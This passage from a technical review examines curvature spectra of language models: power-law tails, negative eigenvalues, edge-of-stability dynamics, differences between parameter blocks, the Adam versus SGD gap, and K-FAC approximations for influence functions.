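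Meterez and colleagues call the tail universal. When they shifted the curves to meet at rank $10^6$, the Gauss-Newton curves matched from rank $10^5$ to $10^7$ at all three batch sizes, with or without Adam's rescaling. The Hessian curves matched less closely. Rescaling the coordinates multiplies the eigenvalue at each rank by a factor that lies between the smallest and largest rescaling and can vary with rank. The match implies that the factor hardly varies in this range, probably because the tail eigenvectors spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each, so each eigenvector averages over many coordinates. The spectra also changed little between 50% and 100% of training.

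### The other 94% of the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues up to rank $10^7$ make up only 6% of the 168 million. The head contains 0.005% of all the eigenvalues, and the range where the tails match, from rank $10^5$ to $10^7$, contains 5.9%. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the other 158 million eigenvalues lie between zero and the value at rank $10^7$, but the measurement does not show how they are distributed in that range.

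The power law cannot continue to the last rank, because at least 786,432 Gauss-Newton eigenvalues, or 0.5%, are exactly zero. As explained earlier, the value and output matrices of a head of width 64 have 4,096 directions along which no prediction changes, and the model has 192 such heads. If the power law did hold to the last rank, the smallest eigenvalue would be only 15 times smaller than the one at rank $10^7$. Instead, the curve must leave the power law and drop to zero somewhere between rank $10^7$ and rank 167.2 million. The true number of zeros could be far larger than 786,432. The size of the text sample does not require any zeros, because 10 million tokens with 8,191 possible directions each could support a matrix of full rank.

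The flat part of the spectrum is also where most of the remaining loss seems to be. Let $g_i$ be the component of the gradient along eigenvector $i$. In a quadratic approximation, moving to the minimum along that direction lowers the loss by $g_i^2 / 2\lambda_i$. By starting Lanczos from the gradient instead of a random vector, Meterez and colleagues estimated how this quantity falls with rank:

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\lambda_i} \propto i^{-\beta}.$$

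In the part of the tail that Meterez and colleagues could resolve, $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the preconditioned Hessian. With $\beta = 0.15$, each tenfold range of ranks contains about seven times as much removable loss as the one before. If $\beta$ were above 1, as theoretical work commonly assumes, the steepest directions would contain most of the removable loss. The estimate of $\beta$ is rougher than that of $\alpha$ because it requires differentiating a cumulative curve, which amplifies noise. To control the noise, Meterez and colleagues first averaged over a wide window of ranks.

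How much these numbers mean for training depends on how close the loss is to quadratic. Meterez and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at each checkpoint with its quadratic approximation, built from the Gauss-Newton matrix, and continuing training on the approximation. From the checkpoint at 90% of training, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the token budget, at every batch size. From the checkpoint at 20%, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the budget. The late spectra therefore describe the loss over distances that training covers, while the early ones describe it only very near the checkpoint.

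### Do the reported power laws agree?

A year before this study, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, reported power-law Hessian spectra in well-trained convolutional networks and large language models. They derived the power law from a maximum-entropy argument. They also found that this structure can predict how well a language model generalizes during training. The usual sharpness measures, which often work for convolutional networks, are nearly useless for predicting generalization in language models. In another version of the abstract, they claim only that the power-law structure can often predict it "in some occasions".

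Meterez and colleagues measured their exponents in the tail, far beyond the vocabulary-sized head, so a power law fitted to the few thousand largest eigenvalues could neither confirm nor contradict their results. A single power law across the whole spectrum would be hard to reconcile with the split near rank 8,192 at batch sizes 1 and 64.

A good straight-line fit on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. A curve whose slope steepens steadily from 0.8 to 1.1 over a hundredfold range of ranks is not a power law, yet a line fitted to points evenly spaced in log rank explains 99.8% of its variance. Extending that line far beyond the fitted range would give badly wrong values.

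*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) provides a real example, using an information metric rather than the parameter Hessian. The metric's eigenvectors correspond to clusters of tokens. A power law explained 99% of the variance between ranks 2 and 80. Over the whole spectrum, though, a single power law beat four alternatives on a standard model-comparison criterion in under 7% of cases, and every spectrum had a crossover between a core and a tail.

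Studies of individual layers also fit the decay over short ranges. Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, typically uses the 20 leading singular directions of a layer's gradient. On most layers of the image networks, a log-normal curve fit the gradient's singular values better than a power law, so Calvo treats the exponent as an effective slope over the chosen range. For Llama 2-7B, *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) shows only that a power law bounds the later eigenvalues from above, which would also be true of many spectra that are not power laws. That result concerns the second derivatives with respect to the singular values of the weight matrices, with all terms between layers set to zero.

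The power law that Meterez and colleagues measured in the Gauss-Newton tail is the best supported of these. It spans a hundredfold range of ranks, it has error bands, and the method recovered known power laws in tests. However, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of only 83 over that range, and the study doesn't compare the power law with a curved alternative. The Hessian exponent of 0.65 is less secure because the eigenvalues fall by a factor of only 20 and the error bands are wider. The gap between this exponent and the Gauss-Newton exponent of 0.96 need not be an error. The Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a remainder, which can shift each eigenvalue by at most the remainder's largest absolute eigenvalue. A shift of that size may be small relative to the eigenvalues in the head but large relative to those in the tail.

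Calvo found that the relation between curvature and gradient size varied with layer type even in a small GPT-2, so it is unclear why the whole model should have a single exponent. If blocks with different exponents contributed independently to the spectrum, the block with the slowest decay would supply a growing share of the eigenvectors at higher ranks. Meterez and colleagues instead found that each block's share was roughly proportional to its parameter count throughout the tail. This suggests that the spectra of the blocks in their model decay at similar rates there, even if their leading eigenvalues behave differently. The study covered only one architecture at one size, so "universal" means independent of batch size and of Adam's rescaling. It is still unknown whether the exponent changes with model size.

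### How large are the negative eigenvalues?

Zhang and colleagues saw most negative eigenvalues disappear during training, but a few large ones could remain and still matter. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the most negative eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, with a small constant added for weight decay. They used more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters. After the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises to its peak, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth as large as the largest positive one.

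In the preconditioned Hessian that Meterez and colleagues measured, by contrast, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the up-projection of the MLP. They suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, which almost never activate. Such a neuron receives almost no gradient, so Adam's running average for its weights shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it inflates whatever curvature is left. For example, dividing a curvature of −0.0001 by $10^{-6}$ gives −100. On this account, the large negative eigenvalues come from Adam's rescaling and do not reflect strong negative curvature in the loss itself.

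Model size cannot easily explain the disagreement, because 168 million parameters is well within the range that Cai and colleagues covered. But the training recipes differed in weight decay, which only Cai and colleagues used, and in how many updates Adam's average covered. In Cai and colleagues' training, it covered about the last 20 updates by default. In Meterez and colleagues' training, it covered at least that many, and usually the last 1% of training. Either difference could affect how many neurons die and how far Adam's average for them shrinks.

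Sampling could also contribute. The most negative eigenvalue of a Hessian computed on a sample of text is, on average, at least as negative as that of the full Hessian. Suppose half of all batches have the Hessian $\operatorname{diag}(1,-1)$ and the other half $\operatorname{diag}(-1,1)$. Each batch has an eigenvalue of −1, but the average matrix is zero. Cai and colleagues avoid this bias with a form of power iteration that draws fresh batches as it runs. Meterez and colleagues used a large fixed sample of 10 million tokens. They checked it against 100 million tokens using the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the check could not detect this bias. A sample is most likely to misrepresent the curvature in directions that depend on rarely active neurons.

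Even a small negative eigenvalue makes gradient descent diverge on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Along a direction with eigenvalue $-0.1$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1 + 0.1\eta$, which is greater than 1 for any learning rate. Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation diverged in this way while actual training stayed stable, and they call this the edge of convexity. They saw it across their runs, whatever the batch size or learning-rate schedule. The higher-order terms of the loss must therefore keep actual training stable along these directions.

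### What sets the largest eigenvalue?

The largest positive eigenvalue depends strongly on the learning rate $\eta$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The distance shrinks if $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the steps overshoot by more each time. The two-parameter loss used earlier has a largest eigenvalue of 4, so the learning rate must stay below 0.5 for the distance to shrink. At $\eta = 0.6$ the factor is −1.4, and the distance grows by 40% per step.

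Cai and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Cohen and colleagues, who trained networks with gradient descent on the full data set. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose to about this limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovered there while the loss kept falling over longer periods, a regime called the edge of stability. A later study found the same for Adam, with the preconditioned Hessian in place of the raw one. The toy GPT in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* did not reach the edge. Its largest eigenvalue was 217, about a ninth of the $2/\eta$ of 2,000 given by its learning rate of 0.001.

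Language models train on small random batches, and the noise lowers the limit. Consider one direction in which the curvature has mean $h$ and variance $v$ across sequences. In a batch of $B$ sequences the variance falls to $v/B$, so each step multiplies the expected squared distance by $(1 - \eta h)^2 + \eta^2 v/B$, apart from a constant amount of added noise. This factor is below one when

$$\eta < \frac{2}{h + v/(hB)}.$$

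For very large $B$, the largest stable learning rate is the usual $2/h$. For small $B$, the noise term dominates and the limit is about $2hB/v$, proportional to the batch size. With $h = 1$ and $v = 99$, the limit is 0.02 at batch size 1, about 0.04 at batch size 2 and 1.82 at batch size 1,024. So training can be at a stochastic edge of stability, where a slightly smaller batch would make it diverge, even though the largest eigenvalue is far below $2/\eta$.

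Meterez and colleagues used this difference to distinguish the two kinds of edge. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's rescaling, and trained for up to 10% of the token budget. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size separately by factors from 1/4 to 4, with ten random orderings of the data. Stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size at batch sizes 1 and 64, as the noise term predicts, but on the learning rate alone at batch size 1,024, as the ordinary limit predicts. Most of training took place within a factor of two of the boundary, and halving the learning rate always made the approximation stable. Meterez and colleagues had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, which they linked to rare tokens and dead neurons, because otherwise nearly all settings diverged after a single spike.

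The theory behind the inequality also wrongly implies that halving the learning rate and the batch size together can never destabilize a stable run, when in fact it sometimes did. Meterez and colleagues conclude that training can be stable in a weaker sense, in which typical runs settle down even though rare, huge deviations make the average squared distance infinite. In their example, each step multiplies the distance by 0 or −2 with equal probability. The average squared distance doubles at every step, but almost every run soon reaches exactly zero.

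Cai and colleagues agree about large batches but not small ones. They also simulated training on a local quadratic approximation, after adding just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues, and looked for the lowest learning rate at which the parameters diverged. At many checkpoints, this rate was close to the one used in training. At batch sizes below a threshold, the simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate they tried, so the edge seemed to disappear. Across five data sets, the threshold tended to be higher where training could use larger batches without raising the final loss.

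The length of the simulations may explain the difference. Meterez and colleagues point out that the simulations in an earlier version of this work ran for at most 50 steps. At batch size 1, 50 steps cover about 51,000 tokens, whereas their own tests ran for up to 300 million. An instability that grows slowly would appear only in the longer tests. Their evidence for a stochastic edge at small batch sizes is therefore the stronger of the two, though it comes from a single model size.

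Both studies found that training moves away from the edge when the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. Cai and colleagues saw training return to the edge after some reductions, as the critical learning rate fell back to the one in use, but not after large reductions. Meterez and colleagues saw the curvature start to grow again during the decay. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) consider measuring the largest eigenvalue directly too computationally demanding for large language models. Even an exact value would partly reflect the learning-rate schedule. Two models with identical tails can differ in their largest eigenvalue because one finished at a lower learning rate. Their counts of "small" eigenvalues, defined as those below some fraction of the largest, would then differ too.

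## How do the spectra of attention, MLP and embedding parameters differ?

Transformers and convolutional networks have similar full spectra, but the spectra of individual parameter blocks vary more within transformers. Zhang and colleagues measured these block spectra at the start of training. In a 40-million-parameter BERT language model, the embedding, attention and MLP blocks had spectra of clearly different shapes, while the convolution layers of the image classifier VGG16 had similar ones. They call such differences block heterogeneity and argue that it helps explain why Adam outperforms SGD on transformers.

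### Comparing the spectra of blocks

Each block is one named group of parameters in PyTorch, such as the embedding layer or the query matrix of one attention layer. The Hessian of a block is the square section of the full Hessian whose rows and columns both belong to that block. It describes how the loss curves when only that block's parameters change. To multiply it by a vector, one can pad the vector with zeros for all other parameters, take an ordinary Hessian-vector product and keep only the block's entries. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 Lanczos steps from each of ten random vectors per block. In GPT-2 they covered the embedding layer, the output layer, and the attention and MLP layers at four depths, but no normalization layers.

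They then compared the spectral densities of every pair of blocks. For two densities $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \int p \log\frac{p}{m} + \tfrac12 \int q \log\frac{q}{m},$$

and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. Averaging over all pairs gives one score per network.

| Network | Average distance between blocks | SGD compared with Adam |
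|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and VGG16 (CNNs) | 0.09 to 0.10 | about equal |
| GPT-2, already pretrained | 18.84 | slower, similar final loss |
| MLP-Mixer | 34.90 | worse |
| BERT | 53.38 | much worse |
| GPT-2, untrained | 83.23 | much worse |
| ViT-base | 286.41 | much worse |

Most of these scores are too large to be Jensen-Shannon distances in the usual sense. The divergence is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the distance at most 0.83, which they reach when two densities do not overlap. The paper and its appendix give the Lanczos settings but no formula for the distance. The code may have summed the integrand over a fine grid without multiplying by the grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.001, this would raise the maximum divergence from 0.69 to 693. The scores would then depend on the grid as well as on the spectra, and the grid may have differed between networks.

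The contrast between CNNs and transformers is probably too large for such a problem to explain. Zhang and colleagues also tried an estimate that needed much less computation, with one random vector, ten Lanczos steps, smaller batches and half of the blocks. BERT's score nearly doubled, to 98.8, and ResNet18's more than tripled, to 0.36, but BERT's was still almost 300 times higher. Smaller differences, such as the factor of three between ViT-base and GPT-2, are much less trustworthy.

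Heterogeneity doesn't require attention. MLP-Mixer, an image model built entirely from MLPs, has a score between those of the CNNs and BERT, and SGD lags behind Adam on it too. In a second control, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the output of every layer in a four-layer MLP by a constant $c$ between 1 and 15 and trained the network to recognise handwritten digits. SGD fell further behind Adam as $c$ grew, which they attribute to growing heterogeneity. But if we ignore the biases, this change multiplies the logits of a ReLU network by $c^4$, about 50,000 at $c = 15$, and the derivatives for every weight matrix by the same factor, so the weight blocks all become steeper together. SGD may instead have fallen behind because the lowest learning rate in the search, 0.0001, was still too high.

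Training seems to reduce heterogeneity. The pretrained GPT-2 in the table had less than a quarter of the untrained model's heterogeneity score, and SGD could fine-tune it to about the same loss as Adam, though more slowly. The two GPT-2 measurements differ in data as well as weights, since the fine-tuning text consisted of instructions and answers. Zhang and colleagues also saw heterogeneity fall during a single ViT-base training run. SGD did better when it took over from Adam halfway through that run than when it started from scratch.

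### Why query and value matrices have different curvature

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the exact Hessian of a single self-attention layer. A short calculation with first derivatives reproduces the paper's main result for the Gauss-Newton part.

Take one attention head at one position, with input vector $x$. The head attends to input vectors $x_j$ with weights $a_j$ that sum to one. Before the output matrix acts, its output is

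$$W_V\, m, \qquad m = \sum_j a_j x_j.$$

A small change $\Delta V$ in the value matrix changes this output by $\Delta V\, m$, which contains the input once.

A change $\Delta Q$ in the query matrix acts through the attention weights. The score of position $j$ is $(W_Q x)^\top (W_K x_j)/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the head, so it changes by

$$\Delta s_j = \frac{(\Delta Q\, x)^\top W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

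The softmax converts this into a change of $\Delta a_j = a_j\left(\Delta s_j - \sum_i a_i \Delta s_i\right)$ in the attention weights. Only differences between scores matter, because raising all of them equally changes nothing. Inserting $\Delta a_j$ into the output gives

$$\sum_j \Delta a_j\, W_V x_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_V\, C\, W_K^\top\, \Delta Q\, x, \qquad C = \sum_j a_j (x_j - m)(x_j - m)^\top.$$

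The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the inputs under the attention weights, so it is quadratic in the input. The derivative for the query weights also contains a factor of $x$, which makes it cubic, while the derivative for the value weights is linear. The Gauss-Newton matrix multiplies the derivative by itself, so the value block grows as the square of the input size and the query block as the sixth power. If all inputs halve while the attention weights stay the same, the curvature falls by a factor of 4 in the value block and 64 in the query block. The key block behaves like the query block.

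By the same formula, query curvature also depends on how widely a head spreads its attention. For a head that attends to two tokens with weights $a$ and $1-a$, $C$ is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 for a 99-to-1 split. Since $C$ enters the Gauss-Newton matrix twice, the query block's curvature is about 640 times smaller in the second case. If the head attends to only one token, the query block is exactly zero, but the value block can still have high curvature.

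Ormaniec and colleagues tested the growth rates on one GPT-2 layer that was learning to add numbers, using cross-entropy loss. The value block grew as the square of the embedding size, as predicted, but the query block grew as the fifth power instead of the predicted sixth. Their theory predicts the fifth power for the remainder, which is zero for the value block because the layer's output is linear in the value matrix. So at initialization, much of the query block's curvature may come from the remainder, which measurements based on the Fisher matrix leave out.

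The softmax causes much of the difference between the blocks. In the same small model, typical entries of the query block were about a hundred times smaller than those of the value block, and removing the softmax made them similar in size. This is consistent with the theory, in which all Gauss-Newton blocks of the layer depend on the sixth power of the input when there is no softmax.

In an MLP without nonlinear functions, by comparison, curvature grows only as the square of the input, whatever the depth. With attention, the growth compounds with depth because each layer uses its input three times. In a stack of $D$ attention layers without softmax, a diagonal block of the Hessian contains $3^D$ copies of the input covariance, or 531,441 for 12 layers. Ormaniec and colleagues see this as a reason why transformers need normalization layers, which keep the vectors at a fixed scale. Placing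 normalization before the attention layer, as is now common, also brought the growth rates of the query and value blocks much closer together. In such models, the spread of attention and the sizes of the other weight matrices can still explain the heterogeneity, but input size alone cannot.

In *Closing the Curvature Gap*, Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025) extended the formulas to a full transformer layer with normalization, an MLP and residual connections, which add a component's input to its output. For the attention part, they proved upper bounds that grow as the sixth power of the input size for queries and keys and as the fourth power for values. The bound for values is looser than the quadratic growth that Ormaniec and colleagues derived and measured, but consistent with it. These upper bounds do not predict how large a block's curvature is in a trained model.

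### Token frequency in the embedding and output layers

The embedding and output (unembedding) matrices have a further source of heterogeneity, because each of their rows belongs to one token. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the output layer. The Hessian block for the row of token $i$ is

$$\text{average of } p_i (1 - p_i)\, h h^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so all rows have similar curvature. Now suppose the model has learned how common each token is and nothing else. For a token that makes up 10% of the text, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.09. For one that makes up 0.01%, it is 0.0001, which is 900 times smaller.

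*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), the doctoral thesis of the 2024 study's lead author, reports this pattern in a small transformer with 256 tokens. The token frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The rows of the output layer started out alike and came to differ during training. The rows of the input embedding differed from the start, in line with token frequency. This makes sense because the embedding of a rare token affects the loss only in the few contexts that contain it.

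### Which blocks are the sharpest?

A distance between spectra does not show which block is steeper. For that, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, measured the trace of the Fisher matrix for each type of block and divided it by the number of parameters. The result is the average Fisher eigenvalue of the block. They sampled the labels from the model, so this is the true Fisher matrix and not the empirical one. In GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the order from flattest to sharpest was

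$$\text{embedding} \ll \text{query, key} < \text{MLP} < \text{value, output} \ll \text{normalization}.$$

Here "output" means the attention output matrix. The order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and then persisted. There was no clear trend with layer depth. Individual embedding parameters varied far more than parameters of other types, which the team attributes to the difference between rare and frequent tokens.

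Normalization layers are sharp partly because they have few parameters. Each gain multiplies one coordinate of a vector before the next matrix acts on it, so raising the gain by 1% has the same effect as raising all the weights that multiply this coordinate by 1%. In a model of width 1,024, that can be thousands of weights. Zhang and colleagues left normalization layers out of their spectra, so their scores exclude the difference between blocks that is largest by this measure.

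Ormaniec and colleagues found smaller Hessian entries for queries than for values in a one-layer model at initialization. Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking in much deeper, trained models, where queries and keys had lower average Fisher eigenvalues than values. The order depends on the relative scale of the query and key matrices, which can change without affecting the model's predictions, so the agreement partly reflects how standard initialization and training balance these matrices.

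Embeddings are the flattest type of block on average, yet in the model of Meterez and colleagues the sharpest directions lay mostly in the unembedding matrix. These results seem to conflict, but they concern different matrices, and the choice of statistic could produce such a conflict even within one matrix. Suppose 8,192 of a block's 8.4 million directions have curvature 1 and the rest have none, so the average is about 0.001. A block with a curvature of 0.01 in every direction would have an average ten times higher, but its largest eigenvalue would be a hundred times smaller. The average suits questions about the typical parameter in a block, whereas the largest eigenvalue determines when training becomes unstable.

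Wang and colleagues used their ranking to speed up training. They kept Adam's learning rate for normalization layers and multiplied it by 10 for embeddings, 8 for queries and keys, 6 for MLPs and 4 for value and output matrices. Models with 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters reached a given loss in nearly half the steps. In a 250-million-parameter LLaMA model, the final loss fell from 2.834 to 2.784. Over half of that reduction came from the MLPs, which hold most of the parameters. Doubling the rate for normalization layers alone slightly raised the loss. These results suggest that Adam does not fully compensate for the differences between blocks. However, the team tuned the four multipliers by hand and used the ranking only to guide their order, so the experiment does not test the measured sizes of the differences.

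### Does heterogeneity explain Adam's advantage over SGD?

The argument of Zhang and colleagues is that SGD applies one learning rate to all blocks, which must be low enough for the steepest and is then far too low for the flattest. They illustrated it with two quadratic losses that have the same nine Hessian eigenvalues, arranged differently in three blocks:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
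| Heterogeneous | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 |
| Homogeneous | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 |

Plain gradient descent converges equally slowly on these two problems. Its best learning rate is $2/(1 + 5000) \approx 0.0004$ for both, and at that rate it takes about 1,700 steps to halve the distance along the flattest direction. A method with one learning rate per block can do far better on the heterogeneous problem. With a rate of 0.5 for the first block, each step at least halves the distance along all three of its directions. Separate rates barely help on the homogeneous problem, because every block contains both very steep and very flat directions. In experiments, Adam easily beat gradient descent on the heterogeneous problem and only matched it on the homogeneous one. The two problems have identical eigenvalues, so one could not have predicted this difference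 from the full spectrum.

The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiment. It covers a simplified Adam that has no momentum and sets its rescaling once, from the first gradient. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For the simplified Adam, the bound is $r \max_l \kappa_l$, where $\kappa_l$ is the condition number of block $l$ and $r$ depends on the starting point. On the heterogeneous problem, $\kappa$ is 5,000, and $r$ was below 1,000 in at least two-thirds of simulations. Zhang and colleagues treat the largest $\kappa_l$ as about 1 and conclude that Adam could be five times faster. But the first block has a condition number of 3, so the bound supports a factor of only about 1.7. Adam's rescaling also made the condition number within each block 7 to 19 times larger, so its whole advantage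 on this problem comes from treating the blocks differently.

Zhang and colleagues claim that heterogeneity is an important cause of the gap between Adam and SGD, but not that it is the only one. The quadratic argument also assumes a block-diagonal Hessian. Zhang's thesis notes that nobody has checked whether large CNNs have one, so the reason Adam has no advantage on them "remains largely open".

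The main rival explanation is based on rare tokens. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Kunstner and co-authors showed that SGD reduces the loss on frequent classes much faster than on rare ones, and that Adam is less sensitive to the imbalance. The output-layer formula suggests a reason, since a learning rate suited to a curvature of 0.09 is 900 times too low for a curvature of 0.0001. On this view, rare tokens are one source of heterogeneity, with single rows as the blocks. The two explanations differ on whether the cause is in the data or the architecture.

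Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested both explanations, tuning the learning rate and momentum of each optimizer. They found that neither imbalance nor attention was necessary for Adam to outperform SGD. A GPT model trained on human DNA, which has only five symbols of nearly equal frequency, had about 11% higher loss under SGD than under Adam. When they replaced the attention layers of a 50-million-parameter language model with convolutions, the gap was 10%, compared with 8% for the original model. Imbalance was not sufficient either. On images with very unequal class sizes, they reproduced the large gap that Kunstner and co-authors had found, then shrank it by 93% by using a more modern ViT and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update.

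A counterexample to the architectural account also comes from a ViT, the type of network with the highest heterogeneity score in 2024. Trained for one pass over a large image collection, it reached about 12% lower loss with SGD than with Adam. This result counts against any rule that ViTs need Adam, but it is less decisive against heterogeneity as an explanation, because the team did not measure the block spectra of this smaller, modernised version.

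They also trained the 50-million-parameter language model with Adam on some layers and SGD on the rest. Using Adam only for the output layer closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. Using it only for the embeddings closed 33%, and only for the normalization layers about 11%. Using it for all three closed 88%. Most of the differences described by theories of query and value curvature are found in the attention and MLP matrices, yet SGD trained these matrices almost as well as Adam did once Adam handled the other layers. For language models, this favours an explanation of the gap based on tokens, although the DNA result shows that such an explanation is incomplete.

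Batch size complicates both accounts. In most of the settings that Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tried, Adam overtook SGD as batches grew, and the batch size at which this happened depended on the data and the architecture. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports a similar effect on noisy versions of the quadratic problems from 2024. The gap between the optimizers was widest when the blocks were heterogeneous, but larger batches helped Adam even when they were not, while SGD gained little. Heterogeneity therefore does not explain why the gap depends on batch size.

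A simple model by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues links this behaviour to the whole spectrum. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank with an exponent below 2/3, the model predicts that SGD does better than Adam at every batch size. If the exponent is above 2/3, it predicts that Adam does better, either at every batch size or only above a certain one. Meterez and colleagues measured exponents in a transformer of 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is above this threshold, and 0.65 for the Hessian, which is just below it. These exponents describe only the tail of the spectrum, and the model assumes that every eigenvector lies along a single parameter, so the comparison does not establish which optimizer would do better.

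Using one learning rate per block has proved useful in practice. Adam stores two running averages for every parameter, which take about 104 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Adam-mini, which Zhang describes in the thesis, replaces the average of squared gradients with a single number per block, dividing query and key matrices by head and other matrices by row. It needs about half the memory and performs as well as Adam or better, so separate learning rates within a block seem to add little. However, its success fits both explanations, because each row of the embedding or output matrix corresponds to a token, so Adam-mini gives each token its own rate. Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole matrices, has since been adapted to divide by head too, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 both use a version that treats each attention head separately.

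## Can the curvature of one layer be measured apart from the others?

One can measure a layer's own curvature by holding all other parameters fixed, but the spectra of separate layers do not add up to the spectrum of the model. Split a small parameter change $\delta$ into parts $\delta_b$, one per block. Apart from the gradient term, the loss changes by about

$$\tfrac12 \sum_b \delta_b^\top H_{bb}\,\delta_b + \sum_{b<c} \delta_b^\top H_{bc}\,\delta_c .$$

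The diagonal blocks $H_{bb}$ determine the first sum. The cross-blocks $H_{bc}$ determine the second, and describe how changing the parameters in one block changes the gradient in another. Blockwise spectra omit the cross-blocks, as do the K-FAC approximation and the influence functions that rely on it. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, note that quantization methods such as GPTQ also treat small groups of weights independently.

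As in the two-parameter loss used earlier, some directions are flat only when parameters from different blocks change together, and blockwise spectra miss them. In transformers, these include changes to a head's value and output matrices that together leave every prediction the same. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, blockwise spectra can miss exactly flat directions but cannot add any. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so if each block's part of a change has zero curvature on its own, the whole change has zero curvature too.

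### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 as a way to approximate and invert the Fisher matrix. Consider a weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $a$ into $s = Wa$. Draw a label from the model's predictions, and let $g$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $s$. The gradient for $W$ is the outer product $g a^\top$, or $a \otimes g$ when flattened into a vector, so the Fisher block for $W$ is

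$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right].$$

K-FAC makes two approximations. It sets all cross-blocks between different weight matrices to zero, and it treats $a$ and $g$ as independent, which turns the average of a product into a product of averages:

$$F_W \approx A \otimes B, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad B = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

A matrix that maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 has 4.2 million weights, so its Fisher block has about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 17.8 million. The eigenvalues of the approximation $A \otimes B$ are the products of each eigenvalue of $A$ with each eigenvalue of $B$, and its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}$.

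These products can be badly wrong. Suppose 60% of tokens activate only the first input and have gradients only at the first output, while the other 40% do the same with the second input and output. The true block has eigenvalues 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. K-FAC gives 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so it assigns positive curvature to two directions that have none.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one by projecting sampled gradients onto it and averaging the squares. This recovers all four eigenvalues in the example, but the eigenvectors of $A \otimes B$ generally differ from those of the true block, and EK-FAC does not correct them. Even the best single Kronecker product may fit the true block poorly. Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues found in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*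 (2026) that in some layers of Llama 2-7B, one such product may leave a noticeable part of the curvature unexplained.

The largest application so far is to influence functions, which estimate how adding a training sequence would change a model's output. The estimate is

$$-\nabla f^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell,$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of the output, $\ell$ is the loss on the added sequence and $\lambda$ is a damping constant. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed it with EK-FAC for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They included only the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed. The same weights act at every position in a text, so they fitted $A$ and $B$ as if positions were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with gradients summed over the whole sequence.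 For an MLP matrix four times as wide at one end as at the other, storing the result takes 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. In the largest models, they saved memory by also dropping some terms within each layer.

Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates on an 810-million-parameter model against a direct optimization of the objective that influence functions approximate. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an iterative method that keeps the cross-layer terms, and both beat a plain dot product of gradients. This supports using EK-FAC to rank training sequences, but it hardly tests the flat part of the spectrum, because the damping was a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. With that much damping, a direction with zero curvature and one with 1% of the mean get almost the same weight.

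### Why neurons in one layer may be nearly independent

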